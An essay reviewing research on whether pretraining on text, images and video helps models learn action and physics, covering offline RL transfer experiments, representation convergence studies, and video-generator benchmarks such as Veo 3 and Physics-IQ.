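Computer use should be easier to record, because software can store every click and keystroke. If a million office workers each let a program record 1,000 hours, the result would be about 114,000 years of action, roughly equal to Goldberg's figure for images and text. The obstacles are privacy and consent, and most past work was never recorded. Even in NetHack, the large public collection of human games doesn't include the players' actions, which is one reason Tuyls and colleagues imitated a program, AutoAscend.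 They could run it for as long as they liked, but the extra games were only examples of how AutoAscend plays.

Video shows people acting, but not which keys they pressed or how hard they gripped a cup. Robotics companies therefore have a strong reason to hope that models trained on pictures, video and text will need less action data.

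## Controlled experiments on transfer between kinds of data

Researchers can test whether pictures and text can replace some of the missing action data by training the same policy from different starting weights. If a network pretrained on pictures beats one that starts from random weights, something useful has transferred. *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Reid, Yamada and Gu, 2022) came closest to testing the argument from faces, because one of its starting points was an image generator. The policy that started from the image generator did disastrously, though probably for a reason that doesn't settle the argument.

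### Starting a policy from an image generator

In offline reinforcement learning, a system learns from stored recordings and their rewards, and never acts during training. Reid and colleagues used a network called a Decision Transformer, which reads each recording as a sequence:

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

Here sₜ is the robot's state at step t, aₜ is its action, and Rₜ is the total reward from that step to the end. The network learns to predict each action from everything before it. To use the trained network, an engineer enters a high value for R₁, which applies Jang's idea of requesting a better result.

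The tasks were to make three simulated bodies run, hop or walk. A score of 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert policy. The researchers averaged the scores over nine sets of recordings, which came from policies of mixed quality.

OpenAI's Image GPT (iGPT) has the same kind of architecture as GPT-2, but it learned to predict pixels instead of words. Both models trained on roughly ten billion tokens. They therefore differ little except in what their tokens represent, although iGPT has twice as many layers.

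| Starting weights | What the network had learned to do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Predict web text | 80.1 |
| Small transformer | Predict Wikipedia text | 78.3 |
| Text half of CLIP | Match captions to images | 76.3 |
| Random | Nothing | 74.7 |
| Image GPT | Predict pixels | 3.7 |

For text, the fairest comparison is between the Wikipedia model and the randomly initialized one, because they have the same number of parameters, while GPT-2 is 144 times larger. Pretraining on Wikipedia added 3.6 points and cut training time for the walking figure from over three hours to 43 minutes. When Reid and colleagues froze the Wikipedia model's main weights and trained only the layers that translate states and actions, scores fell by up to 40%. Pretraining made control easier to learn, but the main weights still needed training on the control tasks.

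The image generator's weights performed far worse than random ones. Reid and colleagues suggest that text and recordings of action are naturally sequences, whereas pictures have to be converted into them. That might explain why training on pictures helps less than training on text, but not why the image generator scored near zero, since a random network hasn't learned anything about sequences either.

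In *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality*, Takagi (2022) repeated part of the experiment and examined the networks in more detail. This time the randomly initialized network was as large as GPT-2. On the hopping task, the network pretrained on text scored 79.5, the randomly initialized one 67.7 and the one pretrained on images 2.6. For the other two bodies, pretraining on text made no real difference, and the network pretrained on images again scored below 5.

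A routine safeguard called gradient clipping caused part of the trouble. At each training step, the program calculates how to change every parameter. If the combined change is too large, the program shrinks all the changes by the same factor. In Image GPT, two groups of parameters in the first layer produced most of the combined change. If they pushed it to 100 times the limit, the program would divide every change by 100, including the changes to millions of parameters that were a normal size to begin with.

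Takagi tried training without clipping, for a quarter of the usual time. The network predicted actions much more accurately, but its scores barely rose. Takagi concluded that clipping was one cause but did not identify the main one. The study used only one or two random seeds (separate training runs from different random numbers), enough to confirm a gap of 65 points but not to explain it.

So the score of 3.7 is weak evidence that models learn nothing useful about action from pictures. It may mostly reflect weights whose scale suits pixels but disrupts training on other data. The policies also received no images. The hopping robot's state is a list of 11 numbers and its action a list of three, so a network that had learned exactly what hopping looks like would have had no way to use that knowledge. Reid and colleagues also tested text models on four Atari games, where the observations are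 pictures, but reported no Image GPT score for those games.

The experiment is evidence against a strong version of weight transfer, the view that learning to generate anything complicated teaches a network general skills for handling sequences. Learning to predict pixels evidently didn't teach the network skills that ordinary further training could use.

### How much of the gain from text is knowledge

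Text pretraining did help with hopping, and Takagi tested why by giving the networks only the current step instead of the usual 20 steps of history. The network pretrained on text still scored 84 on the hopping task, while the randomly initialized one scored about zero. Takagi took this to mean that the network had learned something from text that could substitute for context.

In *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether the text mattered at all by replacing Wikipedia with meaningless sequences from a Markov chain, a process in which each item depends only on the one before. They invented 100 symbols, assigned each symbol random probabilities for what would follow it, and generated a long string. A network can learn only a 100-by-100 table of probabilities from this string. In another version, they drew every symbol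 independently, so a network could learn only that all 100 were equally likely.

| Pretraining data | Average score over 12 sets of recordings |
|---|---|
| None | 67.7 |
| Wikipedia | 69.9 |
| Independent random symbols | 71.3 |
| Random Markov chain | 73.6 |

The scores are lower than in the earlier experiment partly because Wang and colleagues averaged the results from the end of training, while Reid and colleagues used the best result from any point in training. Finding that point in practice would require trying the policy out. Wang and colleagues also ran each test with 20 random seeds, up from three in the earlier experiment.

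Pretraining on the random chain produced more than twice the gain of pretraining on Wikipedia, using 3% of the computation. Chains in which each symbol depended on the previous five did no better than the simplest kind. About half of the total improvement came from the hopping robot.

Wang and colleagues then tried pretraining on random data with an older method whose network doesn't process sequences. The average score rose from 78.0 to 84.9, and independent random data did almost as well. They think useful features probably didn't carry over, and suspect the pretraining made later training run more smoothly.

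*Unveiling Markov Heads in Pretrained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) offers a more specific explanation. A transformer's attention heads set how much each earlier token counts in the next prediction. Zhao and colleagues found that three of the twelve heads in GPT-2's first layer give extreme weight to the latest token, and continued to do so after further training. Switching these heads off changed the policy's actions more than switching off the others.

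Attending mostly to the present helps a model control a hopping robot, whose current position and speed determine most of what it should do, but hurts in a maze, where the right turn may depend on something the agent passed long ago. Zhao and colleagues found that in mazes, a policy started from GPT-2 did worse than one trained from scratch. They greatly narrowed the gap by letting the network learn how much to rely on each attention head.

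Training on a random Markov chain should teach the same habit, because only the latest symbol helps predict the next one. Independent symbols can't teach it, so smoother training probably also accounts for some of the gain.

These results leave little support for the idea that knowledge from Wikipedia transferred to the robots. Pretraining on text provided favourable starting weights and a preference for recent information, but pretraining on random strings helps at least as much. However, hopping is an unfair test of knowledge because nothing in an encyclopaedia helps with it. A robot that has to fetch an apple from a fridge could use facts about apples and fridges if it receives the task in words or pictures.

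### Frozen language models on other kinds of data

Lu, Grover and colleagues (2021) made a bolder claim about text in *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*. They froze nearly all of GPT-2 and trained only the input and output layers, the position markers and some small scaling parameters. They reported that the resulting model did as well at list arithmetic, image classification and protein fold prediction as networks trained in full on each task. If so, training on text would produce a general-purpose processor of which only a small part needs retraining for each kind of data.

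Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, traced this result to a single setting, the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. Lu and colleagues had used the same rate for nearly every task, just below the point at which fully trained networks become unstable. Rothermel and colleagues tried rates from a millionth to a hundredth and kept the best one for each network. They also fixed a fault in the list task's program, which had cut off long problems and deleted the closing brackets, making some problems impossible to solve.

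The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Network | List arithmetic | Handwritten digits | Small photographs | Photographs, one pixel at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, frozen | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| Text weights, frozen | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Random weights, all trained | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| Text weights, all trained | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

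The frozen text model did worse on every task than a model fully trained from scratch, so the claim about a universal processor fails. But it did better on every task than a model with frozen random weights. When Rothermel and colleagues trained all the weights, text pretraining clearly helped with the photographs read one pixel at a time and otherwise made little difference. Some of what a model learns from text does help with pictures, though the tasks involved classifying images, which is much easier than generating them or acting on them.

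The correction also casts some doubt on Image GPT's score. Takagi trained all three networks at the same learning rate, and a rate that suits random or text weights may be wrong for image weights.

### Robots with cameras and instructions

Transfer should work best when the new task uses kinds of data that the model was already trained on. Many recent robot policies start from a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text and outputs text. Engineers can train this architecture on robot recordings either from scratch or starting from the pretrained weights. If they start from the pretrained weights, they can also mix in web data to keep training the abilities the model learned from the web.

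Google DeepMind trained *RT-2* (2023) on a mixture of web and robot data, starting from two existing vision-language models. It represented the robot's actions as text tokens, so the network could output a movement in the same way as a sentence. The researchers report that pretraining on web data gave the robot significantly better generalisation and new capabilities.

To measure how much pretrained weights contribute, *VLM4VLA* (2026) trained three vision-language models twice on the same simulated robot tasks with the same settings, starting once from the pretrained weights and once from random ones. On the Calvin benchmark, which counts how many of five instructions in a row a robot completes, the pretrained versions averaged 3.5 to 4.1 and the random ones 1.1 to 1.8. On the Simpler-Bridge benchmark, the scores were 47 to 55 with pretraining and 15 to 18 without it.

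These gaps are far larger than the 3.6 points that Reid and colleagues got from Wikipedia, but they may exaggerate the benefit of pretraining. The networks were trained with identical settings, and Rothermel and colleagues showed that one learning rate can favour one set of starting weights. The random networks also had billions of parameters, which is a lot to train on robot recordings alone. Reid and colleagues found that larger networks tended to do worse when started randomly and better when pretrained. An engineer without pretrained weights would probably choose a smaller network, so the practical advantage of pretraining could be smaller than these gaps.

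Preserving the pretrained weights also seems to matter. In *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) prepared a vision-language model for robot work in several ways before training a policy from it. Training small sets of added parameters worked more reliably than changing all the model's weights. They conclude that changing the original model too much can destroy something useful for action. Extra training on robot recordings helped further, so pretraining on web data didn't fully substitute for action data.

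The pattern fits the earlier experiments. A vision-language model already represents cups, tables and instructions, all of which a robot with a camera has to deal with. None of these are relevant to a hopping robot that receives 11 numbers as input.

These results, though, leave an important gap in the evidence for the argument from faces. The vision-language models learned to describe pictures and answer questions about them in text. Their success shows that weights trained on images and text together can help with action, but not how much of the benefit came from the pictures. It is also very little evidence about whether learning to generate pictures would have helped.

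### One model trained on everything from the start

To separate those contributions, researchers have to control what the model learns from the beginning. For *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), a team from Meta and New York University that included Yann LeCun did this with models trained on text, captioned images, raw video, and video labelled with the actions that moved the camera.

The training method came from *Transfusion* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which combines the usual methods for text and images by training one transformer both to predict the next token of text and to remove noise from images. Zhou and colleagues found that this scaled much better than converting images into discrete tokens and predicting those. Their 7-billion-parameter model generated text and images about as well as separate models of similar size.

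Training on one kind of data mostly helped the model with the others, according to The Decoder's *LLM text data is drying up*. Adding raw video didn't harm the model's language and slightly improved it on one set of test texts. Adding text improved the generated images for any fixed amount of visual data. Captioned images hurt language a little, which the researchers blamed on the odd style of captions rather than the pictures.

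In the most striking comparison, models were tested on questions about images. A model trained on 20 billion tokens of such questions and 80 billion tokens of other data beat one trained on 100 billion tokens of questions alone. This held whether the other data were video, captioned images or plain text.

This is better evidence for sharing between modalities than the robot experiments, because the language part started from random weights. The visual part of the best version, however, did not start from scratch, since it encoded images with SigLIP 2, an existing model already trained on captioned pictures.

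*More Than Seeing* (2026) avoids that complication by feeding small patches of each image straight into a new network. Its researchers trained models of six sizes with and without the images, keeping everything else the same. At every size, adding images barely changed how well the model learned pure text. Images did help with mixed documents, and they helped more as computation increased. The two studies therefore agree that training on images need not make a model worse at language, but they give little reason to think it makes a model much better.

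Aghajanyan and colleagues' formula for mixed data suggested that competition between modalities fades as models grow. *Beyond Language Modeling* found that language and vision need different proportions of parameters and data, which is another obstacle. For a computing budget C, the best amount of training data grew as C^0.53 for language and C^0.63 for vision.

The difference looks small but compounds quickly. If computation is proportional to parameters times data, the best number of parameters N grows as C^0.47 for language and C^0.37 for vision. The data needed for a model of size N then grows as:

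- N^(0.53/0.47), or about N^1.13, for language
- N^(0.63/0.37), or about N^1.70, for vision

The ratio of the data needed for vision to the data needed for language therefore grows as about N^0.57, where N is the number of parameters. Going from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters multiplies this ratio by 14, and The Decoder reports a factor of 51 at a trillion. Because the two requirements diverge as models grow, a single dense network can't suit both vision and language.

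To reduce the imbalance between language and vision, the researchers used a mixture of experts, in which a small routing network sends each token to only a few of many subnetworks. Their model had 13.5 billion parameters but used only 1.5 billion for any one token. This gave language a large total capacity while letting vision train on a lot of data with little computation per token, and it cut the imbalance in half. The model learned to assign more experts to language than to vision, although the researchers hadn't specified this split. Understanding an image and generating one relied on nearly the same experts, with a correlation of at least 0.90 in every layer.

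That last result supports the argument from faces more directly than any result from robots does. If generating and understanding pictures use the same parts of a network, a network that learns to generate pictures may also learn something about what is in them. However, a correlation in which experts are active doesn't prove that the two tasks share a process, since the same expert could do different work in each.

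The model could also act as a world model, generating the next view from a given view and a movement instruction written as text. It performed competitively with only 1% of task-specific navigation data, so the ability seems to have come mainly from general training. It also produced suitable views for "get out of the shadow!", an instruction unlike any in its training.

But a person chose each movement, and the model predicted what would come into view. The study covered only pretraining, with no reinforcement learning. Its results make predicting observations, one of the two factors of a trajectory, look easier to learn from ordinary video, but it didn't test the choice of goals and actions.

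### Whether different models learn the same picture of the world

Weight transfer would be easier if all good models represented the world in the same way. An engineer might then need only a thin translation layer to connect an image model to a policy. In "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (2024), Huh and colleagues argued that as models become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learned from.

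*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains how Huh and colleagues compared image models with language models by checking whether both place the same things close together. With 1,000 captioned photographs, for example, an image model turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and a language model does the same for each caption. For a photograph of a beagle, a researcher uses the image model's numbers to find the ten nearest photographs and the language model's numbers to find the ten captions nearest to the beagle's caption, then counts how many of these photographs and captions come from the same pairs. Two unrelated models would agree on about 1% of neighbours. Huh and colleagues found that more capable language models agreed more with image models.

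Later work has weakened this considerably. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) checked how much similarity arises by chance. They shuffled the data so that items no longer corresponded, then measured similarity again. Larger models and comparisons across many layers can produce high scores even on shuffled data. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises their finding that, after correcting for chance, the growth in overall similarity with scale largely disappeared, but the growth in shared neighbours remained. As models grow, their representations increasingly place the same items close together, but the distances between items don't converge in the same way.

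*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that vision and language models agree less about which items are nearest neighbours as the collection grows. Among 1,000 photographs, a beagle's nearest neighbours might be any dogs. Among millions, they would be very similar beagles, and the closest matches by picture may differ from the closest by caption. The models nearly agreed on broad categories but agreed less on fine distinctions within them. Longer captions improved agreement only up to a point. The trend Huh and colleagues reported also levelled off with recent language models, so better reasoning no longer brought closer agreement with vision models.

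*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds the philosophical objection that even real convergence might show only that models found the same correlations in their data, some of which could be spurious. The paper recommends testing what a representation lets a model do. That is the right test here too, because these studies compare images with text and include no actions. Two models could agree perfectly about which scenes are similar even if neither could carry out a simple physical task, such as making tea.

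Image and language models share a rough map of categories, which may help explain why vision-language models make good starting points for robots. They are least likely to share fine detail, such as what distinguishes a firm grip from a slipping one.

In his Gradient essay *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, Benjamin Spiegel argues that a shared space of representations isn't a shared space of concepts, because the part of the network that produces each kind of output has to supply important details. One picture has many correct captions, and one instruction has many correct movements. A representation's meaning lies in what the network does with it, so that meaning can differ between drawing, writing and acting. The disagreement over fine distinctions in *Back into Plato's Cave* fits this view.

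Spiegel also doubts that text can supply what pictures lack. A network trained only on lists of Othello moves appears to have learned a world model, since researchers have recovered the state of the board from inside it. But the moves determine the board completely, in a way that a description of a kitchen doesn't determine the kitchen. A language model might classify "the fridge is in the apple" as wrong only because it has learned which nouns fit where, much as it learns grammar. Such a model could write well about kitchens but be little help to a robot in one.

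The robot experiments suggest that Spiegel underestimates what can carry over from one kind of data to another, at least when the text comes with images. *Beyond Language Modeling* also answers part of his complaint that engineers decide in advance how to divide up modalities. Spiegel says he wants such divisions to emerge naturally, and the network's experts did specialise during training. But the network learned text and images by different procedures, and it never had to act.

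Spiegel's alternative is for systems to develop their concepts by interacting with the world, using the same perception for reading and seeing and the same action system for writing and moving. He predicts that scaling up multimodal models is sure to fail in the near term to produce human-level AGI, by which he means a system that can also do physical tasks such as repairing a car or untying a knot. He has much less evidence for his alternative than there is for the approach he rejects. He cites his own experiment, in which programs that classified images developed abstract symbols by communicating with one another, but this task is far simpler than repairing a car.

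## Tests of video generators on physics and puzzles

Video generators are direct descendants of the face generators, but unlike StyleGAN, they have to keep a clip consistent over time as well as across the picture. Making convincing clips therefore requires a model that predicts at least some of what happens next. This prediction is the world-model half of a trajectory. Researchers have tested it by giving the generators puzzles and by comparing their clips with films of real events. The generators did surprisingly well on some puzzles and badly on physics, although part of the contrast comes from how each study counted a success.

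### Puzzles with a video as the answer

In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Veo 3, a video generator made by their employer, Google DeepMind. "Zero-shot" means the model gets an instruction but no worked examples or extra training for the task. The researchers gave Veo a written instruction and a picture to use as the first frame, and Veo generated an eight-second clip.

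In the maze task, for example, the picture shows white corridors between black walls, with a red circle at the start and a green circle at the goal. The video generator is prompted to show the red circle sliding along the white path and stopping on the green circle. A program then checks each frame and rejects the clip if the red circle crosses a wall or the goal moves.

The researchers tried 62 tasks informally, with twelve clips for each, and measured seven others more carefully. Veo 3 sharpened a blurred photograph in all twelve clips and showed a pair of robot hands opening a jar in all twelve. It showed a rock sinking in ten, but numbered bubbles popping in the right order in only one. The researchers judged these clips themselves and took even one success in twelve as a sign that the model has the ability.

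In another task, a person had to get a walnut out of an aquarium. Veo 3 showed someone retrieving it with a tool in eleven of twelve clips, but the tool passed through the glass in all but one of those. A casual viewer might accept most of these clips, much as people accept a generated face, but a person who copied the movements would break the glass.

There were also outright failures. A falling glass didn't break and ended up standing on the floor, a golf ball went into a vase through a neck too narrow for it, and two robot arms folded a T-shirt with impossible movements.

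The table gives some of the measured results. "Best of ten" means the researchers generated ten clips for each problem and counted only the best one.

| Task | Veo 3 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Outline the edges in a photograph (best of ten) | 0.77 out of 1 | 0.90 for a specialised program |
| Colour in each separate object (overlap with the correct areas, best of ten) | 0.74 out of 1 | 0.73 for Google's image editor, Nano Banana |
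| Line up the one to nine animals in a picture (right number, best of ten) | 93% | Veo 2 near chance |
| Solve a 5-by-5 maze (best of ten) | 78% | 14% for Veo 2 |
| Complete the mirror image of a shape on a grid (one attempt) | 8 to 48%, depending on the wording | Veo 2 far behind |

Google announced Veo 2 and Veo 3 only about half a year apart, so the improvement on mazes was fast. But Wiedemer and colleagues don't give the size or training data of either model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from scale.

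The wording of the instruction strongly affected the results. On grids of randomly coloured cells, the best of ten instructions produced a correct mirror image 68% of the time and the worst 4%. Veo 3 also separated objects better against a green background than a white one, possibly because green screens are common in film-making. The researchers conclude that their scores are a lower bound on what the model can do, since a better instruction might always exist. That is fair, but it also means that no failure could show that the model lacks an ability. An agent also has to work from whatever instructions people give it.

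### What ten attempts can hide

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

Scoring the best of ten attempts can make a weak model look strong. In the animal task, guessing a number from one to nine at random would succeed 11% of the time with one attempt and 69% of the time with ten. Veo 3's 93% is still better than guessing, but by 24 percentage points rather than 82.

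Veo 3's 78% score on 5-by-5 mazes is harder to interpret because it counts a maze as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. If all the mazes were equally difficult, the success rate per attempt would be only 14%. If Veo 3 always solved some mazes and never solved the others, the rate would be 78%. The real rate must lie somewhere between, because scores generally rose substantially from one attempt to ten. Veo 2 scored 14% with ten attempts, which would mean 1.5% per attempt if the mazes were equally difficult, so Veo 3 is much better under either assumption.

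As with generated proofs, extra attempts help only if there is a good checker. A program can check a maze for crossed walls, but checking a clip of a robot folding laundry requires knowledge of how cloth behaves, which the generator was supposed to supply. Some of the scores depend on even more help, because they count the best frame anywhere in a clip, and finding that frame requires the correct answer. The researchers therefore also report scores for the last frame, which can be too low because Veo tends to keep things moving after it has finished a task.

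Without a checker, one could take a majority vote among the ten clips. Wiedemer and colleagues tried this on visual analogies, where the model sees one object before and after a change and has to apply the same change to another object. Veo 3 handled changes of colour and size, but on reflections and rotations it scored below the 33% expected from guessing. Voting lowered those scores further because Veo kept making the same mistake, choosing the wrong axis. Voting had helped the imitation chess players because their mistakes differed.

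### Whether frames can be steps of reasoning

Wiedemer and colleagues suggest that the frames of a video could work as a visual chain of thought, which they call a chain of frames. When a model moves a circle through a maze, each frame records how far the circle has got, so the model doesn't have to produce the whole route at once. Each frame also shows the position of every wall, which would be clumsy to describe in words.

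Comparisons with other systems only partly support this. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, did better than Veo 3 on small mazes drawn with keyboard characters but worse on 9-by-9 mazes, and it generally struggled when given the maze as a picture. This suggests that working in pictures helps. But Nano Banana, which draws the entire path in a single edit, matched or beat Veo 3 on rectangular mazes, so a chain of frames wasn't necessary there. Nano Banana failed completely on irregular, hand-drawn mazes, and that result is better evidence that the frames help.

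The way many video generators work is another reason for doubt. A diffusion model can remove noise from all the frames of a clip together, so later frames can influence earlier ones as the clip is generated. The finished clip would then show the steps of a solution in order, even though the model did not find the solution by following those steps.

Some of the reasoning may also have happened in text. Google's service uses a language model to rewrite each instruction before Veo starts, and the researchers think this language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They checked that Gemini 2.5 Pro on its own couldn't reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry puzzles or a robot navigation task from the picture, but they treated the rewriter and the generator as one system everywhere else.

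Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test of the idea in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* Five specialists chose problems from existing collections and rewrote each as an instruction for a video. The problems covered 12 categories, including geometry, physics, counting, charts, medical images and the use of computer screens. Veo 3 generated six clips per problem. The researchers graded its performance as good, moderate or bad, and recorded how many of the six clips succeeded. They call their collection MME-CoF, where CoF stands for "chain of frame".

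Veo 3 could follow a short path with few turns, though not every time. On long routes with many branches, it took wrong turns or jumped suddenly, and failed almost every time. It drifted towards an eye-catching square in the middle of a grid when asked to carry out an exact sequence of moves, and it sometimes made a printer appear out of nowhere when asked to pick one up. When it folded flat patterns into solid shapes, the faces often failed to line up or passed through one another. Guo and colleagues also tested three competing generators, Sora 2, Kling and Seedance. Each had different strengths, but most showed limited reasoning on all the tasks. The researchers conclude that such models are "not yet reliable" on their own and may be more useful as a visual aid to a separate reasoning model.

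The two studies may largely be describing the same behaviour, even though their results seem to conflict. A model that solves a certain kind of problem one time in ten would score 65% on the best of ten attempts, but would have a 53% chance of failing on all six of Guo and colleagues' clips. One study would therefore find an emerging ability where the other would often find none. The stricter count is the relevant one for an agent, because an agent usually can't take back a wrong move in the world.

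### Predicting what a camera recorded

Researchers can also compare a generated clip with what really happened. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) describes two opposing views of what this comparison should show. On one view, a model can't predict the next frame of a video without learning that things fall and how liquids mix, so good prediction is a sign of understanding. On the other, a model that only watches never sees the effects of its own actions and can't easily separate causes from coincidences, as with the brake light that confused the imitation driver. It could produce realistic clips by repeating common patterns.

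To test this, the researchers filmed 66 scenes involving solids, liquids, heat, light and magnetism. In one, a rubber duck stands in the middle of a row of dominoes. A model that has learned only that rows of dominoes fall will also show the dominoes beyond the duck falling. Three cameras filmed each scene twice, which gave 396 clips of eight seconds. The models received the first three seconds, or only the last frame of that footage if they accepted just a single image, and had to generate the next five seconds. All but one also received a written description of the scene.

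The resulting benchmark, Physics-IQ, compares real and generated clips on where, when and how much movement occurs, and on how closely their pixels match. Its basic measure is the area where both clips show movement, divided by the area where either does. This measure is strict. If a ball crosses 100 squares of the picture in each clip and half of those squares coincide, the score is 50/150, or 33%. Because real events such as falling dominoes vary slightly each time, the researchers scale the total so that two real recordings of the same event would score 100%.

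The best of eight model versions scored 29.5%, far short of how closely real recordings match each other, though the score is not the percentage of experiments it got right. How realistic a model's clips looked was unrelated to how well it predicted the physics. This is direct evidence against inferring too much from realistic video, and it applies to the successors of the face generators. Motamed and colleagues also found that models already handled some scenes successfully, and they expected rapid progress.

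The models in that test, such as the first Sora and Runway Gen 3, are now old. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, tested six others, including Sora 2 and Grok Imagine Video, after auditing the benchmark. They found that more than a third of the written descriptions were unclear, and some were false. One described a paintbrush turning on a rotating platform, but the brush was turning, not the platform. Nearly 30% of the videos contained movement that wasn't part of the physical effect under test. Some of this movement was predictable, such as the apparatus turning, but some happened by chance, and no model could have predicted it. The audit led to changes in 57.6% of the samples.

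The scoring formula had a subtler fault. It added up the overlap scores for all the experiments and divided by the total for pairs of real recordings. Suppose two recordings of one experiment overlap by 0.9 and two recordings of another, more chaotic one by 0.3, and a model's clips overlap with the real ones by 0.3 in both cases:

- the original formula gives (0.3 + 0.3) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 50%
- scoring each experiment separately gives 33% and 100%, an average of 67%

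The model did as well as possible on the chaotic experiment, but the original formula gave that experiment only a third of the weight of the other experiment. The new formula weights every experiment equally.

These corrections changed the ranking of the six models considerably. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.46, where 1 means identical, so about four of the 15 pairs of models changed places. Rädsch and colleagues note that developers had already begun using the original scores to guide their work. A small gain on the original benchmark is therefore weak evidence of better physics, and a score on the corrected one can't be compared with the old 29.5% to see whether the gap has closed.

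Priyank Jaini and Robert Geirhos of Google DeepMind worked on the original benchmark, the audit and the Veo 3 study, so the sceptical and hopeful results don't come from rival groups. Video generators could attempt a huge range of visual tasks before they could accurately predict a particular physical event.

### Learning a law or copying the nearest case

Physics-IQ can show that a prediction is wrong, but not why, because nobody outside the companies knows exactly what the models were trained on. In *How far is video generation from world model* (2024), Kang and colleagues avoided this problem by training diffusion models from scratch, only on videos they made with a simulator. The videos showed simple shapes that moved at constant speed, collided, or fell along a curve. The simulator follows exact laws, so they could calculate how every clip should continue.

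The models predicted the motion almost perfectly within the range of speeds and sizes seen in training, and larger models with more data did better. They failed outside that range, and scaling up didn't fix this. The errors suggested that the models were matching each new case to the closest one in their training data rather than applying a physical law.

Suppose a model trained on balls moving at 1 to 4 metres per second is shown one moving at 6. If the model has learned that a free ball keeps its speed, it would put the ball 30 metres away after five seconds. A model that copies the nearest training case would slow the ball to 4 metres per second and put it only 20 metres away. The two models would look the same on any test drawn from the training range.

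Kang and colleagues also examined which features determined the "closest" training example. Colour mattered most, followed by size, speed and then shape. A model trained on red balls and blue squares could therefore turn a blue ball into a square. Colour should not affect the physics here, but a model has no basis for learning this if its training data never include the same motion in different colours.

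In the third kind of test, which combined familiar objects and motions in unfamiliar ways, the models improved as the training data covered more combinations. The study therefore leaves open the possibility that video models can generalise, although adding more of the same data helped little with cases outside its range.

The internet contains an enormous variety of video, and a model trained on enough of it would encounter few everyday situations unlike all of its examples. Premise 3 might then hold even if the model hadn't learned general laws. The experiments are also small and artificial, and a model trained on millions of real scenes might learn laws that aren't needed to predict a few moving shapes. The difference between learning laws and having seen similar examples still matters for an agent, because its own mistakes tend to lead it into situations that the recordings don't cover.

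### Why language models became general first

In *Video as the New Language for Real-World Decision Making*, Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024) point out that the internet is full of both text and video, and that video captures facts about the physical world that are hard to put into words. Yet language models had spread into many kinds of work by then, while video generation was still used mostly for entertainment. If fitting a large generative model to rich data were enough to make it general, one might have expected video models to be the more widely used.

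Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, begins his explanation in the essay *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025) with a tempting inference. Scientists trust a simple theory that predicts a lot, such as Hooke's law for springs. A language model learns by a simple procedure and gains many of the abilities of a mind, so perhaps minds learn by a similar procedure. If so, the procedure should work equally well on video, and a model trained on video should come to understand the world as people do.

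Levine thinks the reason may instead be that language models have a shortcut that video models lack. Text is a product of human minds, so a model that learns to predict it can copy the results of human thinking without discovering how people came to think that way. He calls this "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". A video model has to work out for itself which objects and causes matter, and nobody has yet found a learning procedure that does this as well as a person.

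He gave a more concrete version of the argument in an interview with Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. In his example, a camera points out of a window at clouds, water, cars and pedestrians. A model trained on the footage could spend its whole capacity on how the clouds move and never learn about the people. Written text, by contrast, mostly covers what people care about, because a person has already chosen what to write down.

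*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) argues that language models learn the simplified model of the world that people carry in their heads, not the world itself. It cites an estimate that people take in about a billion bits of sensory information per second but express only about ten in their behaviour. On those figures, people filter out all but one part in 100 million of what they sense before they write anything down. *Beyond Language Modeling* treats this filtering as a loss. According to The Decoder, it also uses Plato's allegory, in which prisoners in a cave see only shadows on a wall, to argue that language models have learned to describe the shadows without ever seeing the objects. Both views can be right, because the filtering removes what a robot needs to know about grip and weight but keeps most of what a lawyer or programmer needs.

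The obvious reply to Levine is that video models were smaller, or reached a large scale later. The results from Wiedemer and colleagues are the best support for this reply, though they don't answer him directly. They observe that Veo 3, like language models, is a large generative model trained on web-scale data, and they suggest that vision may be approaching its own equivalent of GPT-3. GPT-3 also did worse than specialised programs on many tasks, but general language models went on to replace most of those programs. Wiedemer and colleagues compare Veo 3 to a language model that has had its first stage of training but hasn't yet learned to follow instructions or had feedback on its answers.

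Levine told Patel that the idea of getting intelligence by predicting video is older than the idea of getting it from text. Only the large-scale attempts came later. He also said that generating videos hadn't led to systems that could do much besides generate more videos. Veo 3 weakens that claim, because outlining objects and solving mazes are useful visual tasks even if the output is a video. But it isn't a clean counterexample, because it takes its instructions in text, which a language model rewrites first.

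The two explanations are also hard to separate. If most of the detail in a video is clouds and leaves, a model will need to be very large before it gains much by understanding the people. Video models would then have been too small because so much of video doesn't matter, which is close to Levine's view. None of these studies ran a fair test, which would train a text model and a video model with equal computation, keep all language out of the video model, and give both the same problems.

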